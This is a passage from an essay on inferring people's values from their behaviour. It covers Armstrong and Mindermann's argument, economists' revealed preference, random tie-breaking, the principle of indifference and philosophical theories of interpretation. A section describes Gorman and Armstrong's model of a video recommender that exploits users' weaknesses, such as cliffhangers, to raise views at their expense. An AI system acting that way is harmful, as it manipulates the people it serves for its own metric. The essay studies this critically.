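| Dark | Mistake | Mistake |
| Dark | Taste | Mistake |
| Dark | Mistake | Taste |
| Dark | Taste | Taste |

A friend who wants to give him the chocolate he would enjoy most should choose milk if either of the first two rows is correct, and dark if either of the next two is. If either of the last two is correct, the friend should choose milk when the recipient will hear the descriptions and dark when he won't.

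Letting the bidder choose the announcer's number would not settle whether he is prone to anchoring or enjoys naming nearby numbers. If he enjoys naming nearby numbers, he might ask for a low one so that he can enjoy making a low bid. If he knows that he is prone to anchoring, he might ask for the number he would have bid anyway, which cancels the effect. But even if he asks for that number, someone who insists that he is fully rational can add another taste, for naming his own valuation when asked to choose a number.

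According to Armstrong, that explanation sounds contrived because we already assume a lot about people, for instance that they want money for what it can buy and that some know about anchoring and try to avoid it. He thinks these assumptions are true, but that an observer can't infer them from behaviour alone.

*Anchoring vs taste* compares anchoring with an effect that nobody would call a mistake. In one scenario, a person offers £1 for a bar of chocolate after hearing the figure £0.01 and £3 after hearing £100. In the other, the person sees a film scene that reveals whether the bar contains nuts, and offers £1 if it doesn't and £3 if it does. The prices change by the same amount both times. Yet, as *Three anchorings* observes, almost everyone agrees that anchoring is a bias, and no one argues that people really value pricing things close to numbers they have heard. The prices don't show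 which effect is the mistake, so people who agree about this must share an assumption.

### Why random errors are easier to deal with

If the man's errors were purely random, they would largely average out, and "he bids his valuation plus some noise" would be a short description of his planner. But noise explains anchoring poorly, because anchoring errors follow a pattern.

Suppose each bid for milk chocolate also contains a random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of €5. An observer who attributes everything to noise around €40 needs a standard deviation of about €11.2 to cover the bids near €50 and €30. A hypothesis that includes the effect of the number predicts each bid better, by

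log₂(11.2/5) ≈ 1.16 bits

on average. If that hypothesis takes 50 more bits to write down, it will typically overtake the noise hypothesis after 44 bids.

To fit the data, the observer therefore has to include the effect of the number, but the data don't determine whether it belongs in the planner, as anchoring, or in the reward function, as a taste. Both versions gain 1.16 bits per bid and are about equally long. With a heavier penalty on long planners, the observer would classify such mistakes as tastes, and with a heavier penalty on long reward functions, it would classify complicated tastes, such as those in music or cooking, as mistakes.

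Many methods of inverse reinforcement learning avoid the choice by assuming that people are rational apart from noise. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who showed that these methods can fail when people repeat the same mistake. If a man gives in to cake every Monday, the method will infer that he wants cake on Mondays, and each further week of data will strengthen that inference.

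### Would the argument also count against physics?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that Armstrong and Mindermann's argument proves too much. Physicists explain the whole sequence of events E by laws L acting on initial conditions C, so that L(C) = E. This split also has degenerate versions: the initial conditions could be empty and the only law could be "E happens", or the initial conditions could contain all of E and the laws could do nothing. Both are at most slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits. If that were enough to make Ockham's razor useless for finding a person's values, the razor would also be useless for finding the laws of physics, which few philosophers of science would accept.

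Kokotajlo also questioned the conjecture that sensible pairs are longer. A sensible pair might be very complicated and still be the shortest way to produce the policy π. Every degenerate pair contains π, so if the shortest way to write π is "apply this planner to this reward function", the degenerate pairs contain the sensible pair and are slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs do not exclude this.

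In reply, Armstrong agreed that the conjecture has much weaker support than the result about degenerate pairs. But he maintained that a sensible pair contains extra information about which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. For example, it classifies bidding more after a high number as a mistake, and paying more for better chocolate as a preference. He compared this to two compressed files, one that unpacks into a picture and another that unpacks into the same picture plus an intricate second one. The latter file must be larger unless the second picture is easy to derive from the first. Kokotajlo answered that this exception was the point in dispute. Armstrong granted that there might be a simple way to derive the mistakes from the behaviour, but he counted the failure to find one as evidence against it.

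That evidence seems weak, since physicists haven't finished their search for the laws of nature either. But other readers found differences that Kokotajlo's comparison overlooks. One is that the laws of physics act repeatedly, turning each state of the world into the next, so a single history shows what they do with an enormous number of inputs. A planner's input is an entire reward function, and we see the man's planner with only one, his own. To learn whether he would be weak-willed about anything he wanted, we would have to see him want other things and be sure that his planner stayed the same. Another reader expected physics to run on simple laws but would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads.

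Kokotajlo suspected on similar grounds that the razor was insufficient after all. The shortest account of a human brain will probably have many components, and none of them has to correspond to "values" or "mistakes". People would then have to argue about which components a helper should respect.

He also had an answer to the problem of opposite values. Any theory in physics can be twisted by adding two changes that cancel each other out, and we can use the razor to reject the twisted version because it is longer. This works if we can tell which version is the twisted one, but the two original explanations of the lunches are about equally long.

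A more practical difference is that in physics it hardly matters which of two theories we choose if all their predictions are the same. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a rival to general relativity in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No observation could ever favour either theory, but an engineer could use the angels to calculate an orbit just as well. (A reader noted that the difference might matter to someone who cares about angels.)

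Hypotheses about values are not interchangeable in this way, because a helper who accepts the wrong one will do the wrong thing. Another reader illustrated this with two drugs. Perhaps some people drink coffee only because of a weakness they would like to be rid of. People also avoid heroin, but if they tried it, they would behave as though they wanted it. An observer could conclude that they want heroin and that avoiding it is a mistake. A system that acted on this conclusion would supply heroin, even if it perfectly predicted what people do when left alone. Even if Kokotajlo is right and the sensible explanation happens to be the shortest, no later observation would confirm that explanation.

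### Asking people what they want

Asking people what they want doesn't solve this problem, because what they say is also behaviour and so is already part of π. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) gives the example of a dishonest politician, whose speech is evidence of what the politician finds it useful to say. An observer who believes that the man is perfectly rational can likewise treat "I want to eat well" as something he finds it useful to say. Adding everything ever written about psychology to the evidence wouldn't force the observer to change this view, because people had their purposes in writing that too.

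Yet people do work out what others want, often without much effort, and Armstrong rejects the conclusion that no one can know another person's values. He thinks we partly use our own minds as a model, projecting our beliefs and wants onto the other person. This makes the task feel easy, but it also brings in information from outside that person's behaviour.

### The same problem in economics

Economists faced a version of this problem before AI researchers did. Their traditional method, revealed preference, assumes that people choose rationally and infers what is good for them from their choices. *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) shows that this assumption isn't enough, even with unlimited data. People may care about which options they have as well as which one they end up with, so any observed behaviour is compatible with any claim about which situations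 make them better off.

Their extreme example concerns a person who always chooses cake over a painful early death. Let u(x | S) be how good it is for her to get x when the available options are S, and suppose that

u(death | {death}) > u(cake | {cake, death}) > u(death | {cake, death}).

A person might choose cake over death whenever she can, yet be happiest if death were unavoidable. Asking her to choose between having both options and having only death doesn't help, because that choice also gives her a way to avoid death. Economists reasonably use common sense to exclude such preferences, but her choices don't exclude them.

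Less extreme cases are harder to dismiss. Suppose the man would be happier in a canteen that served only fruit, but he always goes to the one with cake. He may know that the cake will tempt him and still refuse to go elsewhere, because that would mean admitting to himself that he is weak. Or he may wrongly believe every morning that he will resist. Kőszegi and Rabin note that simple choices can't distinguish the fully rational explanation from the mistaken one.

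They nevertheless think observers who make a few modest assumptions can often identify mistakes. Suppose a woman has just seen a fair coin land heads three times. For the next flip, she can choose a bet that pays $120 for heads and $90 for tails, or one that pays $85 for heads and $120 for tails. She chooses the second, although it pays less on average, but chooses the first when she has seen no flips. If how much she values money doesn't depend on coin flips, she must believe tails is due, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy.

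Knowing this helps us interpret her other choices. Suppose that, after three heads, she prefers a bet that gives four apples for heads and four oranges for tails to one that gives five oranges for heads and five apples for tails. Since she expects tails, she has given up a piece of fruit for a better chance of oranges, so she presumably likes oranges more. An economist who insisted that she was rational could say instead that she enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads, but then we could not infer anything about her liking for oranges from this choice.

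In a later chapter, *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Kőszegi and Rabin call such a taste for betting "wacky" and argue that the theory that she is making a mistake is better because it also applies in other settings. Both theories fit her choices, so this argument is about which one is more useful.

Rees-Jones (2024), in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, describes a similar and growing practice among economists of modelling people's welfare together with the forces that lead them to unwise decisions. Goldin (2018) shows that when the presentation of the options affects what people choose, economists can still identify some preferences, but only under additional restrictions. He illustrates this with automatic enrolment in pension plans. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational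 agent*, criticise the common practice of treating departures from rational choice theory as mistakes and trying to reconstruct the preferences behind them.

### Beliefs and values can trade places

In decision theory, the corresponding problem is about separating what people believe from what they value. Utility is *state-dependent* if the value of an outcome depends on which state of the world occurs, as the value of an umbrella depends on whether it rains. A rational person who thinks that state s has probability P(s), and who gets a utility of u_s(x) from x in that state, ranks bets by the sum of P(s) · u_s(x) over all states. But for any other probabilities Q(s) that are above zero,

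P(s) · u_s(x) = Q(s) · [ (P(s)/Q(s)) · u_s(x) ].

We can therefore replace the person's probabilities with Q if we multiply the utilities by P(s)/Q(s). This leaves every sum unchanged, so the person's choices also stay the same.

A character in Kőszegi and Rabin's chapter, Fiona, shows how this works. After six heads in a row, she ranks bets that pay x for heads and y for tails by

0.45√x + 0.55√y.

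They conclude that she suffers from the gambler's fallacy and believes that heads has a probability of 0.45 and tails 0.55. But she would make exactly the same choices if she correctly believed that the coin was fair and got a utility of 0.9√x from money after heads and 1.1√y after tails, because 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55.

Suppose a friend has to choose a bet for Fiona. The first bet pays $441 for heads and $100 for tails, and the second pays $100 for heads and $400 for tails. Fiona would choose the second, which scores 15.5 on her formula against 14.95 for the first. If she is wrong about the coin and money is worth the same to her either way, the friend should choose the first bet, which scores 15.5 against 15 when each side has a probability of one half. If money really is worth more to her after tails, the friend should choose the second. The friend could not learn which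 of these is true by watching her place more bets on the coin.

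## Whether breaking ties at random is fair to the hypotheses

When two explanations fit a person's behaviour equally well and are equally short, a procedure that returns a single answer has to choose one. The proposed method picks one at random, with equal probability. This seems to be the fairest part of the method, because it favours neither explanation.

### What a lottery keeps out

In *The Luck of the Draw* (2011), the political theorist Peter Stone argues that lotteries have a "sanitizing effect". A lottery prevents any reason from influencing the result, which keeps out bad reasons but also good ones. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stone thinks this is acceptable only when the bad reasons outweigh the good ones.

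The random tie-break seems to pass this test easily. Before the toss, the procedure uses the two reasons it accepts, fit and brevity. Nobody would openly defend the remaining influences, such as the manager's bonus, the supplier's surplus of cake, or the alphabet.

Stone (2010), in *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, finds that the arguments from indeterminacy, fairness and incentives all rest on the sanitizing effect. In the canteen example, the accepted reasons don't determine an answer, the coin toss favors neither explanation, and the supplier gains nothing by lobbying. This works only if the observer decides in advance which side of the coin stands for which explanation, and accepts the first toss. A manager who can demand a second toss if the first shows fruit raises the chance of cake from 1/2 to 3/4.

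Some people dislike lotteries because they believe a deciding reason must exist. Stone replies in The Irish Times' *Unthinkable* that this belief can be a failure of imagination. His reply holds for the lunches, because no number of further lunches would distinguish between the two explanations.

But the lunches also differ from the cases where lotteries work best. *On Fair Lotteries* (Stone, 2008) describes how James Watson and Francis Crick tossed a coin to decide whose name should come first on their paper about DNA. Either order would have been acceptable, so neither result could be wrong. But if the man does want one dessert more than the other, only one of the two explanations is correct, even though the evidence supports them equally. A coin toss will pick the wrong one half the time.

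### How many hypotheses are tied?

Suppose three equally short explanations remain: "he wants cake", "he wants fruit but is weak-willed" and "he wants fruit but has little self-control". A random draw among the three gives cake a 1/3 chance. But the two fruit explanations state the same values in different words, and merging them raises cake's chance to 1/2. If someone had written nine versions of the fruit explanation, an unmerged draw would give cake only a 1/10 chance. Whoever writes the list can therefore influence the result even when the draw is random.

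Merging duplicates sounds easy, but for hypotheses written as programs no algorithm can always tell whether two of them do the same thing. It is also unclear what should count as a duplicate. In Armstrong's example of the man who bids for chocolate, he prefers milk chocolate on two of the six explanations and dark on four, but milk is the better gift on four of them if he will hear the announcer's descriptions. Suppose all six are equally short. A friend who leaves the gift to chance can do so in at least three ways:

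| What the friend draws | Chance of giving milk chocolate |
|---|---|
| One of the six explanations | 2/3 |
| His favourite chocolate, then one of the explanations with that favourite | 3/4 |
| One of the two possible gifts | 1/2 |

None of the six explanations is a rewording of another, so merging duplicates would not help the friend choose among these draws.

Every such draw relies on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when no reason favours any of them. Carnap's two ways of weighting desserts, by sequence and by total, already showed that the rule needs a list of possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) quotes Terrence Fine's objection that someone truly ignorant about a set of alternatives is also ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions, and that the principle gives different probabilities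 depending on which of these it is applied to.

In an example from physics, two particles are in two boxes at random, and the chance that both are in the left one depends on how we count the arrangements. If we can tell the particles apart, there are four arrangements and the chance is 1/4. If only the number in each box matters, there are three and the chance is 1/3. If two particles can never share a box, the chance is 0. With quantum states in place of boxes, photons follow the count that gives 1/3 and electrons the one that gives 0. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no known particles follow the count that treats them as distinguishable, and nobody could have worked this out without evidence.

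Quantities that vary continuously cause the same problem. Van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, imagines a factory that makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. If all edge lengths are equally likely, the probability that a cube's edge is at most 1 cm is 1/2. But we could equally well describe the cubes by the area of a side, which goes up to 4 cm², or by their volume, which goes up to 8 cm³. The same small cubes have an area of at most 1 cm² and a volume of at most 1 cm³, so their probability is 1/4 if all areas are equally likely and 1/8 if all volumes are.

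The same problem arises with strength of preference as with the cubes. Suppose we know only that the man takes cake on between 50% and 90% of days, and that he usually takes what he values more. If every percentage in this range is equally likely, the chance that he takes cake on fewer than 70% of days is 50%. If instead every difference in value is equally likely, and we measure that difference as the log odds of his taking cake, then the range runs from 0 to 2.197, 70% falls at 0.847, and the chance is only 39%. We therefore can't treat all strengths of preference alike until we choose a scale for measuring them.

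### Can symmetry settle the count?

The best-known defence of indifference concerns a puzzle that the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on it) is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. A chord is longer than the side exactly when its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. If all distances of the midpoint from the centre are equally likely, the answer is 1/2. If all positions of the midpoint inside the circle are equally likely, it is 1/4, because a circle with half the radius has a quarter of the area. If the two ends are equally likely to be anywhere on the circumference, it is 1/3.

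The physicist Jaynes (1973) argued in *The Well-Posed Problem* that the puzzle has one answer. The puzzle does not specify the circle's size or position, so the solution should stay the same if we shrink the circle or move it slightly. The rule that gives 1/3 fails when we shrink the circle, and the rule that gives 1/4 fails when we move it, which leaves 1/2 as the only answer. Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle on the floor, and the lengths of 128 chords agreed with the prediction.

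Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, shows that the same symmetries can produce all three of Bertrand's answers. The meaning of "moving the circle" depends on how we make the chord. A long straw that crosses two overlapping circles has a different midpoint in each, and Jaynes built this fact into his equations. Someone who picks a point inside the circle and draws the chord around it needs different equations, which give 1/4. Drory concludes that tossing straws did not independently confirm Jaynes' reasoning, because that reasoning described straw-tossing from the start.

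Van Fraassen objects that symmetry works only for some problems. For a quantity that cannot be negative and has no special unit, such as length, symmetry is a reason to treat equal ratios as equally likely, so a length between 1 and 2 cm is as likely as one between 2 and 4 cm. This removes the conflict over the cubes, as long as the range excludes zero. If the edge is between 1 and 3 cm, the chance that it is below 2 cm is 0.631, whether we work with lengths or areas.

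The same recipe fails for a glass that holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. It gives a 0.267 chance that at least half is water when applied to the share of water, but a 0.5 chance when applied to the ratio of wine to water. The example is Richard von Mises's, and van Fraassen credits Peter Milne with showing that the recipe fails on it. Van Fraassen adds that Jaynes accepted that the problem remains ambiguous.

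The two explanations of the lunches are symmetric, because reversing both the man's values and his way of choosing leaves his behaviour unchanged. Jaynes requires us to assign the same probabilities whenever we have the same state of knowledge, so an observer who knows nothing else should give the explanations even odds. But the symmetry argument doesn't apply to an observer who believes that people more often take what they want than what they don't, because that belief is a reason to favour one explanation. Even odds are therefore right only for someone with no opinion about how people choose. They also don't imply that half of all people who eat cake want fruit, since, as Jaynes says, having no reason to think one event more likely than another doesn't make them occur equally often.

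### Ties that one bit can break

A coin flip chooses between two explanations only when they have exactly the same length. Whether they do depends on the language they are written in, as with cake and cruit, so the coin flip can't correct a bias in that language.

The rule also reacts too strongly to small differences. If two hypotheses are equally long, each has a chance of 1/2, but if we lengthen one by a single bit, the other's chance becomes 1. Under weights of 2^(−K), the extra bit would only move the odds from even to two to one.

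We could soften the rule by drawing from all hypotheses within, say, two bits of the shortest. If the shortest has 40 bits, one with 42 bits has the same chance of being drawn, and one with 43 has none. Someone also has to choose the margin, and a wider margin usually includes many more hypotheses.

### Fair before the toss, one-sided afterwards

Stone (2009), in *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, considers lotteries for a scarce good to which several people have equally strong claims. He separates fair treatment from fair outcomes, and notes that fair treatment shows only in the intentions of whoever allocates the good, not in who gets it. The same is true of an inference decided by a coin toss. If the coin lands on "he wants fruit", the canteen reaches the same conclusion a fruit seller would have reached, and will serve the same desserts.

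A random tie-break may be unfair to the man whose values are being inferred, but it can't be unfair to a hypothesis such as "he wants cake", which has no claims and isn't harmed by losing. So perhaps the toss should be fair to the man. Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, asks what we can tell people who lose by a random process, and argues that equal chances beforehand are not enough. It must also be true that the loser could easily have won. A canteen that breaks the tie at random and wrongly concludes that the man wants fruit can truthfully tell him this. But when two diners draw lots for the last slice of cake, one diner's loss benefits the other, whereas the man's loss need not benefit anybody.

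How often the canteen tosses the coin matters too. Over 250 lunches, a single toss at the start gives the man the right dessert every time or never. A new toss each day gives him the right one at 125 lunches on average, and between 110 and 140 in about 95% of years. The average is the same, but he no longer risks a whole year of the wrong dessert. Daily tosses are safer when mistakes are small and separate, but they don't help if one mistake can do permanent damage.

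### Equal length and unequal stakes

Suppose the man has never eaten nuts, and that two equally short explanations fit. On one, he has simply never tried them and would enjoy them a little, which we can score as 1. On the other, he is allergic, and eating them would cost him 1,000. Not serving nuts scores 0 either way. A canteen that tosses a coin and acts on the result serves nuts half the time, with an expected value of

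½ × (½ × 1 + ½ × (−1,000)) = −249.75.

Leaving the nuts out has an expected value of 0. The length of a hypothesis is unrelated to how much harm acting on it would do if it were false, so choosing by length and chance alone will sometimes lead to risks that anyone who considered the stakes would refuse.

The hardest tie is between a reward function R and its exact opposite, −R. Armstrong and Mindermann use reversed planners to show that such pairs fit equally well and are nearly equally short, so this is a realistic case. Suppose R gives 1 to cake, −1 to fruit and 0 to no dessert. Then −R gives −1 to cake, 1 to fruit and 0 to no dessert. If R and −R are equally likely, a helper has three obvious options.

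1. *Toss a coin and act on the result.* If the coin is right, the man gets 1, and if it is wrong, he gets −1. The expected value is 0 and the variance is 1. If the helper is managing his medical care and the stakes are 1,000 times as high, the expected value is still 0, but the variance is a million.
2. *Average the two functions.* The average, ½R + ½(−R), is 0 for cake, for fruit and for everything else. A helper who maximises it has no guidance at all. Doing nothing is as good as the most drastic action available, so the helper needs another tie-break.
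3. *Abstain.* No dessert is worth 0 under both functions. The expected value is the same as for the coin, but without the risk.

Every action here has an expected value of 0, so preferring to abstain requires another reason, such as an aversion to risk or the fact that acting usually uses some resources. Regret also gives no reason to choose abstaining over flipping a coin, or the reverse. The coin has an average regret of 1, which is half the worst case for always serving cake, and abstaining also has a regret of 1.

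Abstaining also carries a risk unless doing nothing is neutral under both functions. Suppose the man is choking and the two functions disagree about whether he wants help. Doing nothing is then what he wants under only one of them, so it is as much of a gamble as flipping the coin. A helper who calls it "staying neutral" has in effect chosen the function under which the man wants no help.

### Other ways to treat a tie

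Flipping a coin looks even worse when the explanations are not exact opposites. Suppose the canteen can also serve a fruit tart, worth 0.6 to the man whether he prefers cake or fruit. A canteen that flips a coin never serves the tart, because it assumes one explanation is true and serves the man's favourite dessert under that explanation.

| Rule | Only cake, fruit or no dessert | Fruit tart also available |
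|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin and act on the result | Average of 0, from 1 or −1 | Average of 0, from 1 or −1 |
| Average the two functions | No guidance | Tart, worth 0.6 |
| Act only if both functions rate the action above doing nothing | No dessert, worth 0 | Tart, worth 0.6 |
| Ask, and get a reliable answer | 1, minus the cost of asking | 1, minus the cost of asking |

Epicurus's rule, to keep every hypothesis that fits, is missing from the table because it doesn't determine what to serve. It helps when more evidence arrives. If the man remarks that he wants to eat well, an observer who kept both explanations can move from even odds to 64% for fruit, using the probabilities assumed earlier for how often people say such things. An observer who tossed a coin and discarded "he wants fruit" can't make that update. But anyone who keeps all the hypotheses still has to weight them before acting,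 and so still has to decide how to count duplicates.

Averaging leads to the tart, but it is sensitive to scale. If we double all the numbers under the hypothesis that the man wants cake, the preferences it describes stay the same, but the average now gives 0.5 to cake and −0.5 to fruit. An unlikely third hypothesis can also decide the result. If two exactly opposite hypotheses have 49.5% each and "he wants whatever the supplier has too much of" has 1%, the opposites cancel and the third hypothesis alone determines the dessert.

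Acting only where all hypotheses agree avoids both problems and needs no weights. It suits people in the debate over indifference who would rather express ignorance as a range of probabilities than as a single number. If the probability of "he wants cake" could be anything from 0 to 1, only an action that is better on both explanations is sure to be better. The rule's weakness is that any one hypothesis can block an action. An action that scores higher than doing nothing under R scores lower under −R, so these two hypotheses are enough to block every action. The rule therefore never lets an observer act if they admit all the reward functions that fit some planner.

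Sampling from the posterior means drawing a new hypothesis for each decision according to the current probabilities. At 64% for fruit, the canteen would serve fruit on 64% of days. It would then be right on about 54% of days on average, compared with 64% if it always served fruit. This can still be worthwhile, because an occasional unlikely choice may reveal something. In the tie between the man's two explanations, no choice can reveal anything, so the canteen would keep experimenting without learning which explanation is correct.

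Asking for more evidence helps only if the evidence bears on the tie. Take the man's remark again, with the same assumed probabilities of 0.9 for people who want fruit and 0.5 for people who want cake. If he says that he wants to eat well, the canteen should serve fruit, which is then worth 9/14 − 5/14, or about 0.29. If he doesn't, it should serve cake, which is worth 5/6 − 1/6, or about 0.67. He says it with probability 0.7, so listening to him before choosing raises the expected value from 0 to

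0.7 × 0.286 + 0.3 × 0.667 ≈ 0.4.

That is a good return on one question, but it all comes from the assumed 0.9 and 0.5.

### When chance is still a good way to choose

A random choice is easiest to defend when every tied option would be acceptable, as with the order of Watson and Crick's names. It's also reasonable when one option is better but nobody can find out which in time, the stakes are small and similar on both sides, and whoever would otherwise choose has an interest in the result. For example, a coin is probably a better tie-breaker than a canteen manager whose bonus depends on the choice.

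Chance is also useful before the final choice. The observer can randomise which explanation to test first, or the order in which the counter displays the desserts. If there are too many tied hypotheses to examine, the observer can draw a large random sample instead of just one. Suppose one in ten of the tied hypotheses implies a nut allergy. A single draw has a nine in ten chance of missing the allergy, but the chance that a hundred independent draws all miss it is about 1 in 38,000. These odds still depend on how we count the hypotheses, but the observer can now see that some of them imply an allergy and leave out the nuts.

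If the man has to leave in a minute, nobody can ask him which dessert he wants, and only one will fit on his tray, the canteen staff may as well toss a coin. They should record that they did, so that nobody later mistakes the result for evidence of what he wants.

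## Which added assumptions settle the matter, and whose they are

To choose between cake and fruit other than at random, the canteen has to assume something about the man that his lunches cannot reveal. Armstrong calls this a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what counts as a value or a mistake that can't be inferred from behaviour. If the canteen assumes that people usually take what they value more, it will choose cake. If it assumes that what people say after thinking it over counts for more than what they put on their trays, it will choose fruit.

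### What the assumptions have to supply

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, measure the missing information as entropy, H, which is the amount of uncertainty in bits. A reward function and a planner together contain more of it than the policy does:

H(R, p) > H(π).

Since the pair determines the policy, the difference is the uncertainty about the pair that remains for an observer who knows the whole policy. If the two explanations of the lunches are equally likely, it is one bit. If the six explanations of the chocolate bids are equally likely, it is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, however many bids the observer watches.

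Those bits have to come from somewhere else. In machine learning, an unsupervised system looks for patterns in unlabelled data, and a semi-supervised one learns from data in which some examples are labelled. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that no system can learn human values unsupervised. It needs at least a few labels, and the normative assumptions serve as those labels.

An assumption can supply a lot of information and still not help. Suppose the friend who is buying the man chocolate assumes that the effect of the announcer's number is a mistake, as nearly everyone would. That cuts the six explanations to three, which supplies one bit of information, but whether milk or dark is the right gift still depends on which of the three is true. If the friend instead assumes that any effect of the words "sweet" and "sour" is a real change in enjoyment, four explanations remain, which supplies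 only about 0.58 bits. Yet if the man will hear the descriptions, milk is the right gift under all four. A helper needs only the assumptions its actions depend on.

Gorman and Armstrong give examples of several kinds of assumption. One comes from the understanding of other minds that people rarely notice they have: if someone is red in the face and shouting insults at you, they are probably angry with you, and this is bad. This involves two steps, recognising the anger and judging that it is bad. A system that had learned only the first might detect that a man goes red and shouts whenever the cake runs out, but have no basis for deciding whether to order more cake or less.

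Other assumptions rank a person's preferences, such as by putting moral values above tastes. Suppose the man thinks it is wrong to eat meat but has a sausage every Thursday. The sausage is a lapse if moral values come first, but otherwise he may just have a mild objection to meat and a stronger liking for sausages. Others cover how to idealise someone's preferences, such as by removing unconscious prejudices and fears, and how to extend them to situations the person has never met. Gorman and Armstrong think that a complete list would be far too complicated to write by hand.

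### A recommender that knows people's weaknesses

They also wanted to know how dangerous a system is if it has learned only part of this, and built a model of a video recommender to find out. Each day the recommender picks one of 1,000 videos, and it earns a point if the user watches to the end. Five numbers between 0 and 1 describe features of the video that matter to people's preferences, such as genre and storyline. Another five describe features that work on their irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Each user has ten matching numbers. If Δ_R is the distance between user and video on the preference numbers and Δ_p the distance on the others, the chance that the user watches to the end is

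e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²).

The video is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to the user, where 0 is the value of doing something else. So it is a good use of the user's time only if Δ_R² is below 0.1, and the tricks are worth nothing at all. Averaged over 150 users, the results were roughly these:

| Recommender | Chance that the user watches to the end | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Knows everything, wants views | 77% | −2.4 |
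| Knows everything, picks what the user would prefer | 46% | +3 |
| Knows nothing at first, wants views | Below 40% at first, then rising | Negative, moving towards −2.4 |
| Knows only preferences at first, wants views | Between the first and third rows | Least harmful at first, then worse |
| Knows only irrationalities at first, wants views | Same as for preferences | Most harmful at first, then better |

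Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for a system to know people's irrationalities than their values. A system that knows only what people want has to offer them some of it to get its way, whereas one that knows only their weaknesses can exploit those weaknesses and give people nothing in return. They recommend that AI systems learn values directly, instead of learning biases first and then deducing values from behaviour. They add that a system may need to know most or all human preferences before anyone deploys it without restrictions.

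The size of the harm depends on numbers that Gorman and Armstrong chose, so the model illustrates the danger but doesn't measure it. The formula for watching treats the two sets of features alike, so viewing records could never reveal which set contains the preferences. Gorman and Armstrong decided to count cliffhangers as a trick and storylines as a preference. Most people would agree, though some viewers presumably love a cliffhanger. If somebody swapped the labels by accident, the recommender in the second row would optimize only for the tricks, and its viewing figures would look normal.

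### Charity towards the person

Donald Davidson's "Radical Interpretation" (1973) addresses a similar problem in the philosophy of language, that of an interpreter who does not know a speaker's language. The speaker accepts a sentence as true because of both what it means and what he believes, so his acceptance alone reveals neither, much as a choice depends on both a planner and a reward function. Davidson's answer is a principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is consistent and mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards, and works out the meanings from there. Elsewhere he extends the principle to values, so that the interpreter also expects the speaker to want mostly good things. This excludes the degenerate explanation that the man wants to do anything but what he does, because he would then fail to do what he wants at every meal.

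David Lewis published a paper with the same title in 1974. He supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asks how those facts determine Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis proposes six constraints on the answer, and three of them bear directly on the canteen:

- *Rationalisation.* Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. This rules out "he wants to do anything but what he does" and also "he wants nothing", since neither gives him a reason to take cake.
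- *Charity.* Karl should believe and want what he ought to, which for Lewis means roughly what we believe and want, or would in his place. "He wants to do exactly what he does" passes the test of rationalisation perfectly but fails this one. Hardly anybody would value cake until Thursday and fruit on Friday for no further reason.
- *Manifestation.* Karl's beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say. This gives some weight to the man's remark that he wants to eat well.

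Together, rationalisation, manifestation and charity exclude all three degenerate pairs, which simplicity could not do. But they do not settle whether the man wants the cake or the fruit. Rationalisation favours "he wants cake", and manifestation favours "he wants fruit but is weak-willed". Charity's answer depends on who applies it, since a pastry cook in the man's place would want the cake and a dietitian would want the fruit.

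Lewis expected the complaint that charity relies on nothing better than our own opinion, and he replied by asking whether anyone would rather we used an opinion we don't hold. That is a fair answer to someone who demands an interpretation from no point of view, but it is less help to the man, whose two interpreters each sincerely use their own opinion. Lewis also believed that if somebody proved that two really different interpretations perfectly satisfied all the constraints found so far, this would only show that there were more to find. Armstrong and Mindermann's examples give us a reason to look for more constraints, but no reason to expect that the search will end with a single answer.

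Daniel Dennett treated interpretation as a way of predicting behaviour. Taking the *intentional stance* towards something means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. We do this with people, and with chess computers when we expect them to defend a threatened queen. The stance is worth taking if it lets us predict behaviour without working out the mechanism that produces it.

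None of the degenerate explanations simplifies the man's behavior, because each contains his whole policy. The assumption of rationality also excludes the reversed planner and the planner that ignores all values. But "he wants cake and usually takes it" simplifies his behavior exactly as much as "he wants fruit and usually fails", so the conclusion that he wants cake comes from the assumption of rationality.

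Dennett held that whether the intentional stance works on a given system is an objective matter, even if only someone who uses it will notice. jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, goes further and denies that there is an "observer-independent fact" about whether a system is an agent. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, mostly agreed but thought it understated how insufficient the stance is for aligning AI. That seems right for someone who has to choose the man's dessert, since successful prediction doesn't tell them which one he wants.

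### June Ku's MetaEthical.AI

The most detailed attempt to turn charity into an algorithm is probably MetaEthical.AI, a project by June Ku, who came to AI safety from academic philosophy. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, she assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the adult brains in it. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* outlines the procedure in plainer terms. It runs as follows.

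1. *Find decision algorithms that mirror the brain.* We can let a brain state develop and translate the result into beliefs and preferences, or we can translate the first state and let the algorithm run from there. An algorithm qualifies only if both routes always lead to the same place.
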